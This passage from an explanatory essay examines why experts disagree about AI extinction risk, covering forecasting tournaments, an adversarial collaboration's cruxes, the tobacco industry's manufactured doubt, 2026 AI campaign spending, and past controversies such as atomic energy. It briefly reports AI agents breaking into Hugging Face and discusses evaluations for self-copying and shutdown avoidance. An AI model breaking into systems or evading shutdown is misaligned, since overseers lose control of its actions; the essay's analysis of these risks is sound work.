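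The experts' advantage disappears when the other subjects are included. Both groups expected clean-energy technology to improve faster than it did, and the experts were further off. Their median forecast was that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters predicted $4.50, and the actual figure was $7.50. The experts also predicted that machines would remove 0.60 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters predicted 0.32 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million. Perhaps experts tend to expect fast progress in their own field, which would have made their forecasts more accurate for AI in those years but less accurate for hydrogen.

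Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than simple rules that extended the current trend or assumed no change. Those rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

### Why the record may not carry over to 2100

The institute checked whether participants with more accurate short-run forecasts gave higher or lower estimates of the long-run risks. It found correlations close to zero, so the results so far give no reason to prefer one group's view of 2100. Short-range skill could still be useful for the longer question, because the two groups had nearly the same accuracy, and 38 questions, many of them about slow-moving quantities, are a weak test of who understands AI.

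A more basic problem is that someone can be right about how capable AI will be and still be wrong about the risk of extinction. Forecasting an Olympiad medal requires a judgment about capability, while forecasting extinction also requires judgments about what such systems would do, whether they could kill everyone, and how people would respond.

After the tournament, the organizers asked participants to suppose that AGI, defined roughly as cheap AI that can fully replace human labor, had arrived by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median estimate for human extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. Agreeing that AGI was coming would therefore have reduced the experts' estimate from about nine times the superforecasters' to six times. Extending the question to 2200 narrowed the relative gap more than assuming AGI did, with the superforecasters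 at 3% and the experts at 7%.

So a superforecaster surprised by the Olympiad result could reasonably revise their expectations of AI a lot and their estimate of extinction risk only a little. A proponent may answer that faster progress leaves less time to make AI safe, so it should make the risk higher as well as nearer. That is a good argument, but it depends on how much safety work needs calendar time, which the benchmark results don't measure.

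### Eight weeks of argument about AI alone

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with fewer people and one subject, AI risk. This was an adversarial collaboration, a research project that opponents design or carry out together so that neither can blame the other's methods for the result. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes 11 "concerned" participants and 11 "skeptics". Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters and two were experts. The concerned participants were all experts, whom the institute found through the effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project.

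For eight weeks they read background material, wrote forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. They estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which civilization never recovers:

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end |
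|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The concerned group lowered its estimate by five percentage points, but many participants did not attribute their changes to the arguments. At the end, the higher estimate was still more than 160 times the lower one.

The institute found moderate evidence against the idea that the two sides had simply misunderstood each other, since each could summarize the other's arguments well. But a reader who compared the summaries noticed that the skeptics had left out the concerned group's first argument for its own position, that survival requires many things to go right, some of them unlikely.

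The omission matters because of how probabilities multiply in arguments with many steps. Suppose a catastrophe requires five things to happen in turn. If each has a 73% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the catastrophe has a 21% chance. If each has a 26% chance, it has a 0.12% chance. These are nearly the two groups' final estimates, yet the groups would differ less than threefold on any single step. Suppose instead that survival requires five safeguards, each with a 95% chance of holding if the earlier ones have held. The chance that all five hold is 77%, which leaves a 23% chance of disaster. People therefore tend to reach a lower estimate of the risk when they treat disaster, rather than survival, as the outcome that needs explaining.

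Small changes of belief are common in adversarial collaborations on other subjects too. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in them, about 34% reported some change of belief, 24% reported none, and 41% gave answers that the researchers classed as complicated. Some scholars in the last group said they had learned when their own theory held and when their opponent's did.

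### Looking for the cruxes

The participants' main task was to find cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds about the larger question. The institute wanted questions that would resolve by 2030, and scored each by how much its answer could be expected to change each participant's view.

Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial collab*, the page for the institute's data and code, gives the example of Eve, who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 3%. She sees a 15% chance that a cyberattack will kill or injure at least 100 people before 2030, but her 3% would stay the same either way, so the question is useless to her as a crux. Suppose instead that such an attack would raise her estimate to 10%. To be consistent, she must then lower it to about 1.8% if no attack happens, because her two possible future estimates, weighted by their chances, have to average 3%. Her estimate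 would move by about two percentage points on average, which would make the question a good crux.

The best cruxes the participants found were weak. The institute expected one of the strongest to close about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points between the median pair of participants. This is less surprising given that both sides would already have moved if they knew of a question that would bring them together and roughly agreed on the likely answer. They can expect a question to bring them much closer only if they disagree about how it will turn out. For example, a concerned participant might give a dangerous discovery a 50% chance, and plan to raise their forecast from 20% to 25% if it happens or lower it to 15% if it doesn't. That participant expects no change on average. A skeptic who gives the discovery a 10% chance expects the same participant's forecast to drop to 16%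 on average.

The strong crux was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown. The skeptics seldom found theoretical arguments persuasive, but they said a real demonstration would change their estimates. The concerned group would worry less if several more years of progress produced no such finding.

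Most other cruxes mattered to only one group. The concerned participants ranked questions about alignment research highest. The skeptics were more interested in new lethal technologies and in AI systems that seek power in harmful ways. An answer that reassured one group might not reassure the other. One question that was highly informative for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. A person can reasonably learn from colleagues who have studied the evidence, but the members of a group might also all wait for someone else to change their mind first.

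AI's near-term economic effects and progress in many of its capabilities were not strong cruxes for either group. This helps explain why the 2026 results did not end the argument. A benchmark score, faster research at Anthropic and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis are all evidence about capability, which was not what these participants mostly disagreed about.

Both groups expected very capable AI. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant fields. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force that determines the future, with a median of 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the skeptics. Their estimates of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years were closer, at 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the skeptics. Severe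 harm included a great loss of population or well-being as well as extinction. The groups disagreed largely about whether the harm would come this century and whether it would amount to extinction.

The institute traced part of the remaining gap to general outlook. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from what happened to other large mammals when humans reached most continents, and gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments. A commenter on the institute's post asked whether the concerned group reasoned this way about everything or only about AI, in which case it might be special pleading. Another replied that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to supply an argument, while people who expect continuity can point to the record. Both points are fair, but the second doesn't show that complicated arguments about the future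 are usually right.

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues later published the project in *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), with a subtitle about "the limits of adversarial collaboration".

### Have any of the cruxes resolved?

Most of the questions resolve in 2030, so it is too early to compare the two groups' short-run forecasts. The question about dangerous abilities could get a positive answer sooner. The OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is relevant to that question but doesn't obviously meet its terms. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post on the forum LessWrong had already complained that the criteria differed greatly in difficulty. One was that copies of an AI system start new copies when someone shuts one down. Another was that a system infiltrates secured private computing clusters and runs there in a decentralized way,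 which the reader thought would take a team of human engineers.

Breaking into a company's platform resembles part of the harder criterion, but a break-in alone doesn't show that the agents could copy themselves or survive a shutdown. The question also requires a finding by evaluators. METR's November report on Anthropic doesn't contain one, because METR measured the speed of research. A skeptic who promised in 2023 to take real demonstrations seriously should still count the attack as some evidence, whether or not it formally settles the question.

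### Three questions in the background

Fisher and Severini (2025), two political scientists at Georgetown University, think the dispute has less to do with AI than with beliefs about history. In *Making AI Inevitable*, they divide the participants into "transformationalists", who expect AI to transform society, and skeptics, who doubt that it can or will. They argue that anyone who takes a position must answer three questions, at least implicitly, and that science can't prove the answers.

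The first is whether intelligence can exist outside biology, and whether people could recognize it if it did. The philosopher John Searle argued that it can't exist outside biology. If he is right, no amount of engineering would produce it.

Futurists such as Ray Kurzweil look for trends that run through all of human history, or even back to the Big Bang, and extend them decades ahead. Most academics distrust such long trends. The economist Daron Acemoglu, for example, limited his estimate of AI's economic effects to ten years.

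Experts still disagree about what path technology follows. Kurzweil accepts that each technology grows quickly and then levels off in an S-curve, but he thinks new technologies take over in time to keep overall growth exponential. Theodore Modis, a critic who has fitted S-curves to many trends, thinks the whole process will level off. His method has failed too. In 2005 he expected internet use to settle at around 72%, but in the United States it has since passed 90%. Fisher and Severini say the path depends on whether innovations or bottlenecks grow faster. If bottlenecks grow faster, technology stagnates. If the two keep pace, progress is steady, and if innovations grow faster, it accelerates without an obvious limit.

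By one estimate, research productivity halves about every 13 years. This is evidence for bottlenecks, but it doesn't settle whether research can grow fast enough to offset the decline. To do so, the amount of research would have to double every 13 years, or grow by about 5.5% a year. It could grow much faster than that if AI systems can do research, but it may not if they can't or if experiments remain slow.

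The adversarial collaboration partly tests this account. The question of biology did little to divide the participants, since both sides' median forecasts for very capable AI were around 90%. A skeptic could accept that machines will outperform people at nearly every kind of mental work and still agree with Searle that they won't really think, but that wouldn't make the machines any less dangerous.

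Time frames and the path of technology fit much better. The skeptics' belief that the world changes slowly is an answer to the third question, and the four centuries between 2045 and 2450 show how much can depend on it. But the concerned group's favorite precedent, the extinction of large mammals, concerns what intelligence does to competitors, not exponential growth. Fisher and Severini also write that a transformationalist has to argue that technology will keep progressing exponentially. That requirement is too strong, because the skeptics in the project expected very capable AI by 2100 without believing in rapid change generally.

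The three background questions also leave out most of the cruxes. Fisher and Severini set aside whether AI's effects will be good or bad, but the participants' best cruxes concerned this issue, including whether alignment research succeeds, whether AI systems seek power, and whether lethal technologies appear. Two people could give the same answers to all three questions while one puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% and the other at 0.12%. The questions help explain why people disagree about whether AI will transform society, but not why they disagree about its danger. Evidence could resolve some of that disagreement about danger, though the evidence found so far would change people's views only slightly.

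### What the authors of rival scenarios agree on

In November 2025 the magazine *Asterisk* published a joint statement by five authors from opposite sides of the dispute. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen had helped write *AI 2027*, and Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan had written *AI as Normal Technology*. They used "strong AGI" for systems far more general than those that existed then, and agreed on these points, among others:

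- Until strong AGI arrives, AI will behave like a normal technology, but strong AGI arriving in the near future would not.
- Most existing benchmarks will probably saturate soon, yet AI may still fail regularly at mundane tasks, and strong AGI may not arrive this decade.
- AI will matter at least as much as the internet, and its spread through the economy is generally good.
- Nobody has solved alignment, and AI should not make important decisions or control critical systems.
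- Governments should learn to track the industry, require more openness from it, and watch for a secret intelligence explosion.

These authors disagreed on a different question from the institute's participants. The skeptics of 2023 expected very capable AI this century but doubted it would be catastrophic. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with their opponents that strong AGI would be a break with the past if it came soon, but doubted it would.

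Both sides expected benchmarks to saturate, so a near-perfect score doesn't favor either. A discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement, would count against Narayanan's framework, though he allows for the possibility. Evidence against *AI 2027* would be several years in which AI systems master every benchmark and do much of the research at the companies that build them without causing a rapid takeoff.

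## Do money and reputation keep the dispute going?

The Forecasting Research Institute rewarded people for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. The public argument about superintelligence has no such rewards, and many participants have money or a reputation at stake. Seth Baum used the tobacco industry as his model for how people might deliberately spread doubt about superintelligence. Historians know what the cigarette companies said in public and, unusually, what their executives believed in private.

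### The tobacco strategy

Medical researchers published the first solid evidence of the dangers of smoking in 1950. The presidents of four of America's largest tobacco companies decided to pay a public relations firm to challenge the evidence that smoking could kill, and on 15 December 1953 they met John Hill, the head of Hill and Knowlton, at the Plaza Hotel in New York. Farnam Street reproduces this account from *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway.

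Hill persuaded the executives to pay for science instead of shunning it. Together they founded the Tobacco Industry Research Committee in 1954. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, the plan was to fund research, stir up controversy among scientists and amplify those who doubted that smoking caused disease.

The companies could use real uncertainty for this, because medical studies usually yield probabilities. Suppose smoking raises a person's lifetime risk of lung cancer from 1% to 15%. Then 85% of smokers never get the disease, and some people who never smoked do. A company can truthfully point to both facts and ask the government to wait for more research. In a 1969 memo, a tobacco executive wrote, "Doubt is our product" (quoted in Teagarden's 2018 review of *Merchants of Doubt*). The executive thought doubt was the best way to compete with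 the facts the public had already heard.

The tobacco industry also wanted famous scientists on its side. The physicist Frederick Seitz had worked on the atomic bomb program and been president of the National Academy of Sciences, but according to Teagarden, he knew almost nothing about the medical evidence. From 1979 to 1985, he ran a program for the R. J. Reynolds Tobacco Company that gave $45 million to biomedical researchers. *Merchants of Doubt*, as excerpted in Eliason's notes, says the program was meant to generate evidence and cultivate experts who could defend cigarettes in court.

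Oreskes and Conway don't think money was the main motive of Seitz and his allies. They describe these men as fierce anti-communists who saw regulation as a step toward socialism and later disputed the evidence on acid rain and global warming for the same reason. So someone can take an industry's money and still believe what he says.

Lawsuits and whistleblowers eventually exposed millions of pages of internal documents, and researchers published the first study of them in 1995. The documents showed that the companies had known their products were harmful and addictive. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* also describes a 1989 planning document showing that companies knew voluntary limits on marketing didn't work and promoted them to prevent binding ones.

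In 2006, federal judge Gladys Kessler found the major cigarette makers guilty of civil fraud and racketeering, 56 years after the first solid evidence that smoking was harmful. She ruled that they had conspired for decades to deceive the public about the risks of smoking, but she imposed only minor sanctions (Los Angeles Times, *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*). She also faulted them for publicly denying the danger of second-hand smoke when they acknowledged it in their own documents (CNNMoney, 2006). The companies denied any wrongdoing.

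### Honest doubt in other people's hands

Baum contrasts politicized skepticism with intellectual skepticism, which seeks a better understanding of the question, and accepts that one statement can have both motives.

Other people can also use an expert's sincere doubts for political ends. A lobbyist opposing a law on AI-assisted hacking, for example, might quote a professor who thinks superintelligence is impossible. Baum suggested that skeptics who dislike this could decline speaking invitations where their remarks would be used politically.

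People can use sincere alarm in the same way. In November 2026, according to Common Dreams, Senator Bernie Sanders cited Geoffrey Hinton's fears about losing control of AI and called for a ban on superintelligence and a national halt to building data centers. Many people oppose data centers because of electricity bills, so Hinton's warning may help a cause that has little to do with it, even if both men are sincere.

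In 2018 Baum found nobody running advertising campaigns against the idea of superintelligence, but he saw hints of politicized doubt. Some academics seemed to be protecting their field's reputation after the AI winters. Steven Pinker's doubts supported his broader argument about human progress. Executives such as Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook had a business reason to present software as harmless. Baum said he had no documents showing anyone's motives.

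### What the campaign money argued for

Baum couldn't find large political spending in 2018, but it exists now. Leading the Future, a fund created in August 2025, supports candidates who want light national regulation of AI. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose firm has put billions into AI companies. Common Dreams' *Watchdog's Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered* reports that an affiliated group, Build American AI, urged Congress to override state AI laws.

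The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) says the super PAC copied a method that had worked for the cryptocurrency industry in 2024. Its advertisements discuss whatever matters to voters, such as immigration, and might not mention AI. When its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, talks about AI, he promises jobs and victory in the race against China. Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* reports that the group also opposes a "patchwork" of state rules.

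None of these arguments requires anyone to doubt that superintelligence is coming. The argument about China is stronger if AI will be extremely powerful, since there is little reason to race toward a modest technology. Cigarette makers, by contrast, had to dispute the science because few people would accept lung cancer in order to beat a foreign competitor. Hunt comes closest to politicized skepticism when he calls the other side "extreme ideological gatekeepers", but he is attacking his opponents rather than their evidence.

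Public First, a fund that favors stricter oversight, had raised $80 million by the time Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* appeared, half of it from Anthropic. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives the results of the November 2026 elections:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter oversight |
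| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |
| Spending on Alex Bores, author of New York's AI law | $8 million against | $15 million for |

Bores lost his primary by 39% to 35%, as UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections* reports. But the number of winners is a poor measure of either fund's influence, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. Donors also can't be sure that the candidates they back will support their positions. Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida after the fund spent over $2 million on advertisements supporting him, came out in favor of state regulations that its donors oppose. Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million after OpenAI employees objected.

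Nearly all the corporate money in the tobacco case was on one side, whereas in 2026 AI money funded both sides of the argument about regulation, and the side that wanted more regulation spent more.

### Warnings from the builders

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused his employer and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Dario Amodei replied that he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. Four days later, he published an essay urging companies to improve their models more slowly. *The men building AI want us to fear it* (Samrat X and Sharma, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, endorsed the essay. At the time, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and METR was finding that the company's own progress had roughly doubled in speed.

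In November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" and that people could lose control of it. He asked the industry to leave its "default path". Baum had counted Wang's boss, Zuckerberg, among the skeptics in 2018. Will Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, broadly agreed with Wang's essay but pointed out that Wang never said Meta would slow down or that the government should force it to.

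In December 2025, James O'Sullivan's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* called such warnings "a strategy for power". O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, thinks they present company leaders as the only people able to protect the public from what their companies are building. The leaders can then justify haste by saying that a less careful rival might get there first. Meanwhile, he writes, the public pays less attention to existing harms, such as software that sets the pace of warehouse work and fires people who fall behind. The advocacy group AlgorithmWatch similarly argues that ideas about AGI risk attract outsized resources because they suit Silicon Valley's ambitions.

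O'Sullivan says the role of reluctant guardian requires minimal regulation, but Anthropic gave about $40 million to a group that wants more regulation. A critic could answer that strict rules would hurt small competitors more than they hurt Anthropic. That may be true, but if supporting regulation and opposing it both count as signs of self-interest, Anthropic's position on regulation is not evidence of whether its warnings are honest.

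O'Sullivan also says that forecasts keep placing AGI five to 20 years away, which is close enough to attract investment and far enough off to delay accountability. In AI Impacts' surveys, however, the date by which machines were given a 50% chance of doing every task went from 38 years away in 2022 to 18 at the end of 2024. O'Sullivan was writing mainly about the industry, though, and most of the people surveyed don't run AI companies.

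The claim about distraction is harder to test, because nobody knows how much more attention AI's present problems would have received without public fear of superintelligence. That fear evidently hadn't displaced concern about present problems by election day in 2026, when two-thirds of voters thought AI would do more harm than good and 43 cities voted to restrict data centers.

Fithian makes the most damaging complaint against the companies by comparing what they say with what they do. Amodei and Wang can answer that stopping alone would let competitors take the lead. But we would expect that answer from a frightened executive and from one who never meant to stop, so it doesn't show whether their fear is sincere.

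Skeptics have interests too. Yann LeCun's company, AMI Labs, needs investors and engineers to believe that language models won't reach human-level intelligence. But he argued for a different approach years before he founded it, so the company can't be the original reason for his view. Other skeptics have no company to promote. Newport wrote, in response to the Anthropic employees who had warned of billions of deaths, that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI can create superintelligent AI. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein said, "There is no risk superintelligence is coming." She thinks the danger lies in the people who control the technology.

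### How predictions attract money

In the sociology of expectations, sociologists of technology study predictions partly as actions that change how other people behave. Harro van Lente, who helped develop the field in the 1990s, described how a promise can turn into a requirement. Once enough people accept that a technology is coming, researchers and companies feel obliged to work on it to avoid falling behind, and their sponsors expect them to deliver what was promised.

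O'Sullivan describes the same process with AGI. Investors fund it because it seems near, researchers join the companies those investors fund, and governments hesitate to regulate a national champion. Other kinds of AI research then lose staff and money. He concludes that a prediction can come true because it "commanded resources", even if it was not accurate when it was made.

Suppose a company has a 10% chance of building AGI within ten years if it raises $1 billion, and a 30% chance if it raises $100 billion. Either forecast would be correct if investors believed it, because they would provide $100 billion if they believed the chance was 30% and only $1 billion if they believed it was 10%. But belief can make a forecast correct in this way only if extra money improves the chances. If the company's method can't lead to AGI, the company will only find that out sooner with $100 billion.

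Warnings can attract money, just as promises can. An executive who says a product could end civilization is also saying it is extraordinarily powerful, which may interest investors as much as regulators. Philanthropists who fear superintelligence have paid for research centers and policy groups, and O'Sullivan thinks this funding influences which subjects young researchers choose. Doubt can attract money too, since LeCun's prediction that language models will fall short is a reason to invest in an alternative.

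Reputation affects what people are willing to say. Eryk Salvaggio (2025), in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, compares being a skeptic at an AGI conference to attending a service of someone else's religion. In the policy discussions he has joined, people who raise doubts apologize for sounding skeptical and insist that they aren't. After the AI winters, computer scientists instead avoided sounding like believers. In both settings, counting the opinions people expressed would overstate how much they agreed.

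Salvaggio writes that the AI risk community "is not full of cynics and frauds" but of well-meaning people. He worries that talk of imminent superintelligence makes lawmakers and customers trust today's fragile systems too much.

### What would prove manufactured doubt or alarm?

The tobacco documents were damning because they showed that the companies' public statements contradicted what they privately knew. Similar proof of manufactured doubt about superintelligence might be an AI company's internal report that the technology was near and dangerous, together with payments to professors for saying the opposite. Proof of manufactured alarm might be an internal forecast that superintelligence was many decades away, made while the company's leaders were telling the public it was imminent. Payments alone would prove less, since a company can pay experts who already agree with it.

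No document of either kind appears to have become public, but Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI has made some private messages public. In May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was almost certainly no, so it would be good if someone other than Google developed it first. The email is evidence that Altman didn't invent the worry later to sell a product, but it also shows that he saw the worry as a reason to compete from the beginning.

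METR has made the most direct comparison of public and private information. After reading a private version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, it concluded that the public version understated the company's acceleration. A company manufacturing alarm would probably exaggerate. The understatement might suggest that Anthropic was playing down the danger, but it doesn't show intent, and Anthropic had invited METR in and let it publish the criticism. The redactions prevent outsiders from looking further.

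No damning documents have surfaced, but that is only weak evidence that none exist. Someone who searched for the tobacco industry's secret documents in 1970 would have found very little, because the first study based on them did not appear until 25 years later.

People in 1970 could see that the tobacco industry's doubts were unreasonable without reading its secret memos, because the US Surgeon General had reported on the health hazards of smoking in 1964 and the medical evidence came from researchers outside the industry. No comparable body of evidence exists about superintelligence, so an honest skeptic and a paid one may say the same things. Oreskes and Conway blame the news media for giving equal time to a few dissenters from a scientific consensus. Equal time is much less misleading when experts are as divided as they are about AI.

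### Why a motive does not refute a claim

A motive can make a person's statement useless as evidence without making it any less likely to be true. Suppose an executive would have a 60% chance of warning the public if AI were dangerous and a 20% chance if it weren't. A warning would then be evidence of danger, because it would be three times as likely if AI were dangerous. Now suppose warnings are good for business, so the executive would have a 60% chance of issuing one either way. The warning would no longer be evidence of danger, and a listener who had put the chance of danger at 10% should stay at 10%.

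The executive's warning would be evidence against the danger only if the executive were more likely to give it when there was no danger than when there was. That is possible, but a critic needs a reason to think so, and a financial motive alone isn't one. Similarly, a listener could ignore LeCun's reassurances because of his company without becoming more afraid of AI.

Statements deserve more weight when the speaker sacrifices something to make them. Coxon gave up a job at a leading AI company, which makes it more likely that he meant what he said but is much weaker evidence that he was right.

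Samrat X and Sharma think people wrongly treat the leaders' self-interest and the danger as alternatives. They suggest that AI company bosses may be trying to fool the public and that AI may also kill everyone. In the tobacco case, too, the danger of cigarettes didn't depend on whether executives were honest. Medical research showed that smoking causes cancer, and the documents separately showed that the companies had lied about it.

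### Who has to prove what?

Nobody can yet prove that superintelligence would be safe or dangerous, so the outcome of a policy debate may depend on which side has to prove its case. Baum warned that companies could abuse this by demanding certainty before they accept any restriction, as the tobacco industry did. If only a catastrophe could conclusively prove the danger, the proof would come too late to be useful.

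Narayanan and Kapoor argued the other side in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). A forecaster can estimate a probability from past cases, derive it from a tested theory, or rely on judgment. Extinction caused by AI has no past cases and no such theory, so forecasters must rely on judgment, and nobody can check whether anyone's judgment on this question is good. They argue that a government must justify restricting people's freedom with reasons that those who disagree could accept, and that an expert's guess is not such a reason.

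Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", but that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate.

However, an unreliable estimate may be too low as well as too high, and a government that does nothing is also relying on a guess. As a rough calculation, suppose a catastrophe would do 1,000 units of harm and a precaution would halve its probability. The precaution is worthwhile if it costs less than 500 units times the probability of catastrophe. The skeptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project ended with a median of 0.12%, so they should pay up to 0.6 units. The concerned group, at 20%, should pay up to 100. Both groups should accept a measure that costs less than 0.6 units and reject one that costs more than 100, so they need to settle whose probability is better only for measures in between.

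This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's recommendation to choose policies that would help even if the risk turned out to be negligible. They object to expensive measures that only a high estimate of the risk could justify. They add that restrictions can themselves do harm, for example by concentrating a powerful technology in a few hands. If so, a precaution might increase the risk it was meant to reduce, and the calculation would have to include that possibility.

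The calculation also fails if someone treats extinction as an infinite loss, because any precaution would then be justified, however small the probability. Sanders comes close to this when he asks whether people shouldn't "do everything in our power" to prevent a catastrophe. Taken literally, that would rule out weighing the benefits a ban might prevent, including the medical advances that supporters of AI expect. The same reasoning could justify racing to build superintelligence, if someone saw even a slight chance that a hostile government would otherwise build it first and use it to destroy everyone else.

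Salvaggio would start with the most likely harms. One advantage is that people can study bias in automated decisions now, whereas they can propose any catastrophe they can imagine. But severity matters as well as likelihood. People insure their houses against fire, though fires are rare, because the damage can be so great.

O'Sullivan distrusts warnings of superintelligence, but he suggests that developers could be required to demonstrate that a system is safe before they release it. Such a rule would shift the burden of proof to the companies without requiring anyone to agree on the probability of extinction. But it is difficult to decide what counts as a demonstration. Alvin Weinberg pointed out that no finite experiment can prove that something is totally harmless. A strict standard would therefore amount to a ban, while companies might be able to meet a loose one with paperwork alone.

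In the United States, the burden currently falls in practice on those who want new rules. A federal law has to pass both houses of Congress and avoid a veto, so it is much easier to block than to pass. As Hunt said after the 2026 elections, AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". A group that opposes regulation can therefore stop a bill by keeping 41 senators from voting for it, without having to convince the public that superintelligence is a fantasy.

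## How did earlier disputes of this kind end?

Expert disputes about technologies that nobody had yet built have ended in several ways. The experts had no existing cases to study, unlike doctors, who could find out whether smoking causes cancer by studying people who already smoked.

In a 1987 essay, the philosopher Ernan McMullin distinguished three ways that scientific controversies end. He defined a controversy as a "publicly and persistently maintained dispute", a definition that *Controversies in science* borrows. A controversy ends in resolution if argument and evidence bring the participants to agree. It ends in closure if something else stops it, such as a government decision, a loss of funding or the authority of one side. It ends in abandonment if people lose interest, retire or die while the question is still open. Many writers use "closure" for any ending, so "closure by other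 means" is a clearer name for McMullin's narrower kind.

A dispute can end without proving either side right. In the 1830s, British geologists argued about the age of some rocks in Devon. About a dozen leading specialists eventually agreed on an answer neither side had started with, a new geological period, the Devonian. A couple of marginal figures still disagreed, both with that answer and with each other.

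It can be hard to tell how a dispute ended. Allan Franklin would say that evidence resolved the argument over Joseph Weber's gravitational waves, while Harry Collins gives more credit to other factors. Narasimhan (1994) quotes McMullin's advice to study reasons and motives case by case, without assuming either a rational or a social explanation.

### Atomic energy

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told the British Association for the Advancement of Science that anyone who claimed people could use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal" and with present knowledge was "talking moonshine" (Badash, 1986).

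Rutherford knew that splitting a nucleus could release energy, because John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had split lithium nuclei with fast protons in his laboratory the year before. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary*, he objected that accelerating the protons took far more energy than the reactions gave back. If each nucleus that splits releases 20 times the energy of the proton that hit it, but only one proton in a million hits a nucleus, the experimenter puts in 50,000 times as much energy as comes out.

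Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had recently left Germany, read about the speech in London. In *England 1933* (1967), a transcript of his recollections, he describes thinking about Rutherford's remark as he walked the streets that autumn and suddenly seeing how a chain reaction might work. Historians dispute the exact timing. The neutron, discovered in 1932, has no electric charge, so unlike a proton, it doesn't lose its energy to the surrounding atoms. If a nucleus that absorbed one neutron released two, those could split two more nuclei without anyone supplying the energy for each new hit.

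A chain reaction grows only if each reaction causes, on average, more than one further reaction. After 100 generations, an average of 0.9 reduces 100,000 reactions to fewer than three, while an average of 1.1 turns one reaction into nearly 14,000. I. J. Good's intelligence explosion depends on a similar ratio between one generation's gain and the next.

Szilard didn't know of an element that would behave this way. He patented the idea in 1934 and spent years testing candidates. The British Admiralty was keeping the patent secret, and in December 1938 he suggested to them that it be withdrawn. The same month, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found evidence that neutrons can split uranium.

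Early in 1939 the physicist Isidor Rabi asked his fellow physicist Enrico Fermi about the possibility of a chain reaction in uranium. Fermi's first answer was "Nuts!", according to *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He then explained that he meant the possibility was remote, about 10%. Rabi replied that 10% is not remote if it means that people may die of it. By the spring, physicists in New York and Paris had found that uranium releases more than one neutron for each nucleus that splits. They could measure this on a laboratory bench and use theory to work out what it implied at a much larger scale.

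On 2 December 1942 Fermi's team at the University of Chicago started the first reactor, a stack of graphite and uranium that at first produced about half a watt. Fermi had changed his mind and built something he had once doubted. The Spectator's *Rutherford and the Atom* notes that Rutherford, who died in 1937, did not live to see a chain reaction. In McMullin's terms, the dispute ended in resolution. The reactor started nine years after Rutherford's speech and only four after the discovery of fission in Berlin, although wartime secrecy kept the public from learning about it until August 1945.

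### Neural networks

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, introduced the perceptron in 1958, a simple neural network that learned from examples to sort patterns. After a press conference that July, newspapers reported that the US Navy, which was funding the work, expected it to lead to a machine that could walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its own existence.

A basic perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and switches on if the sum exceeds a threshold *t*. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that such machines could not do certain tasks. The best-known example is "exclusive or", in which the output should be on when exactly one of two inputs is on. When both inputs are off, the sum is 0 and the output must stay off, so *t* can't be negative. Each input alone must switch the output on, so each weight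 must be greater than *t*. The two weights together are then also greater than *t*, so the machine wrongly switches on when both inputs are on, however it is trained.

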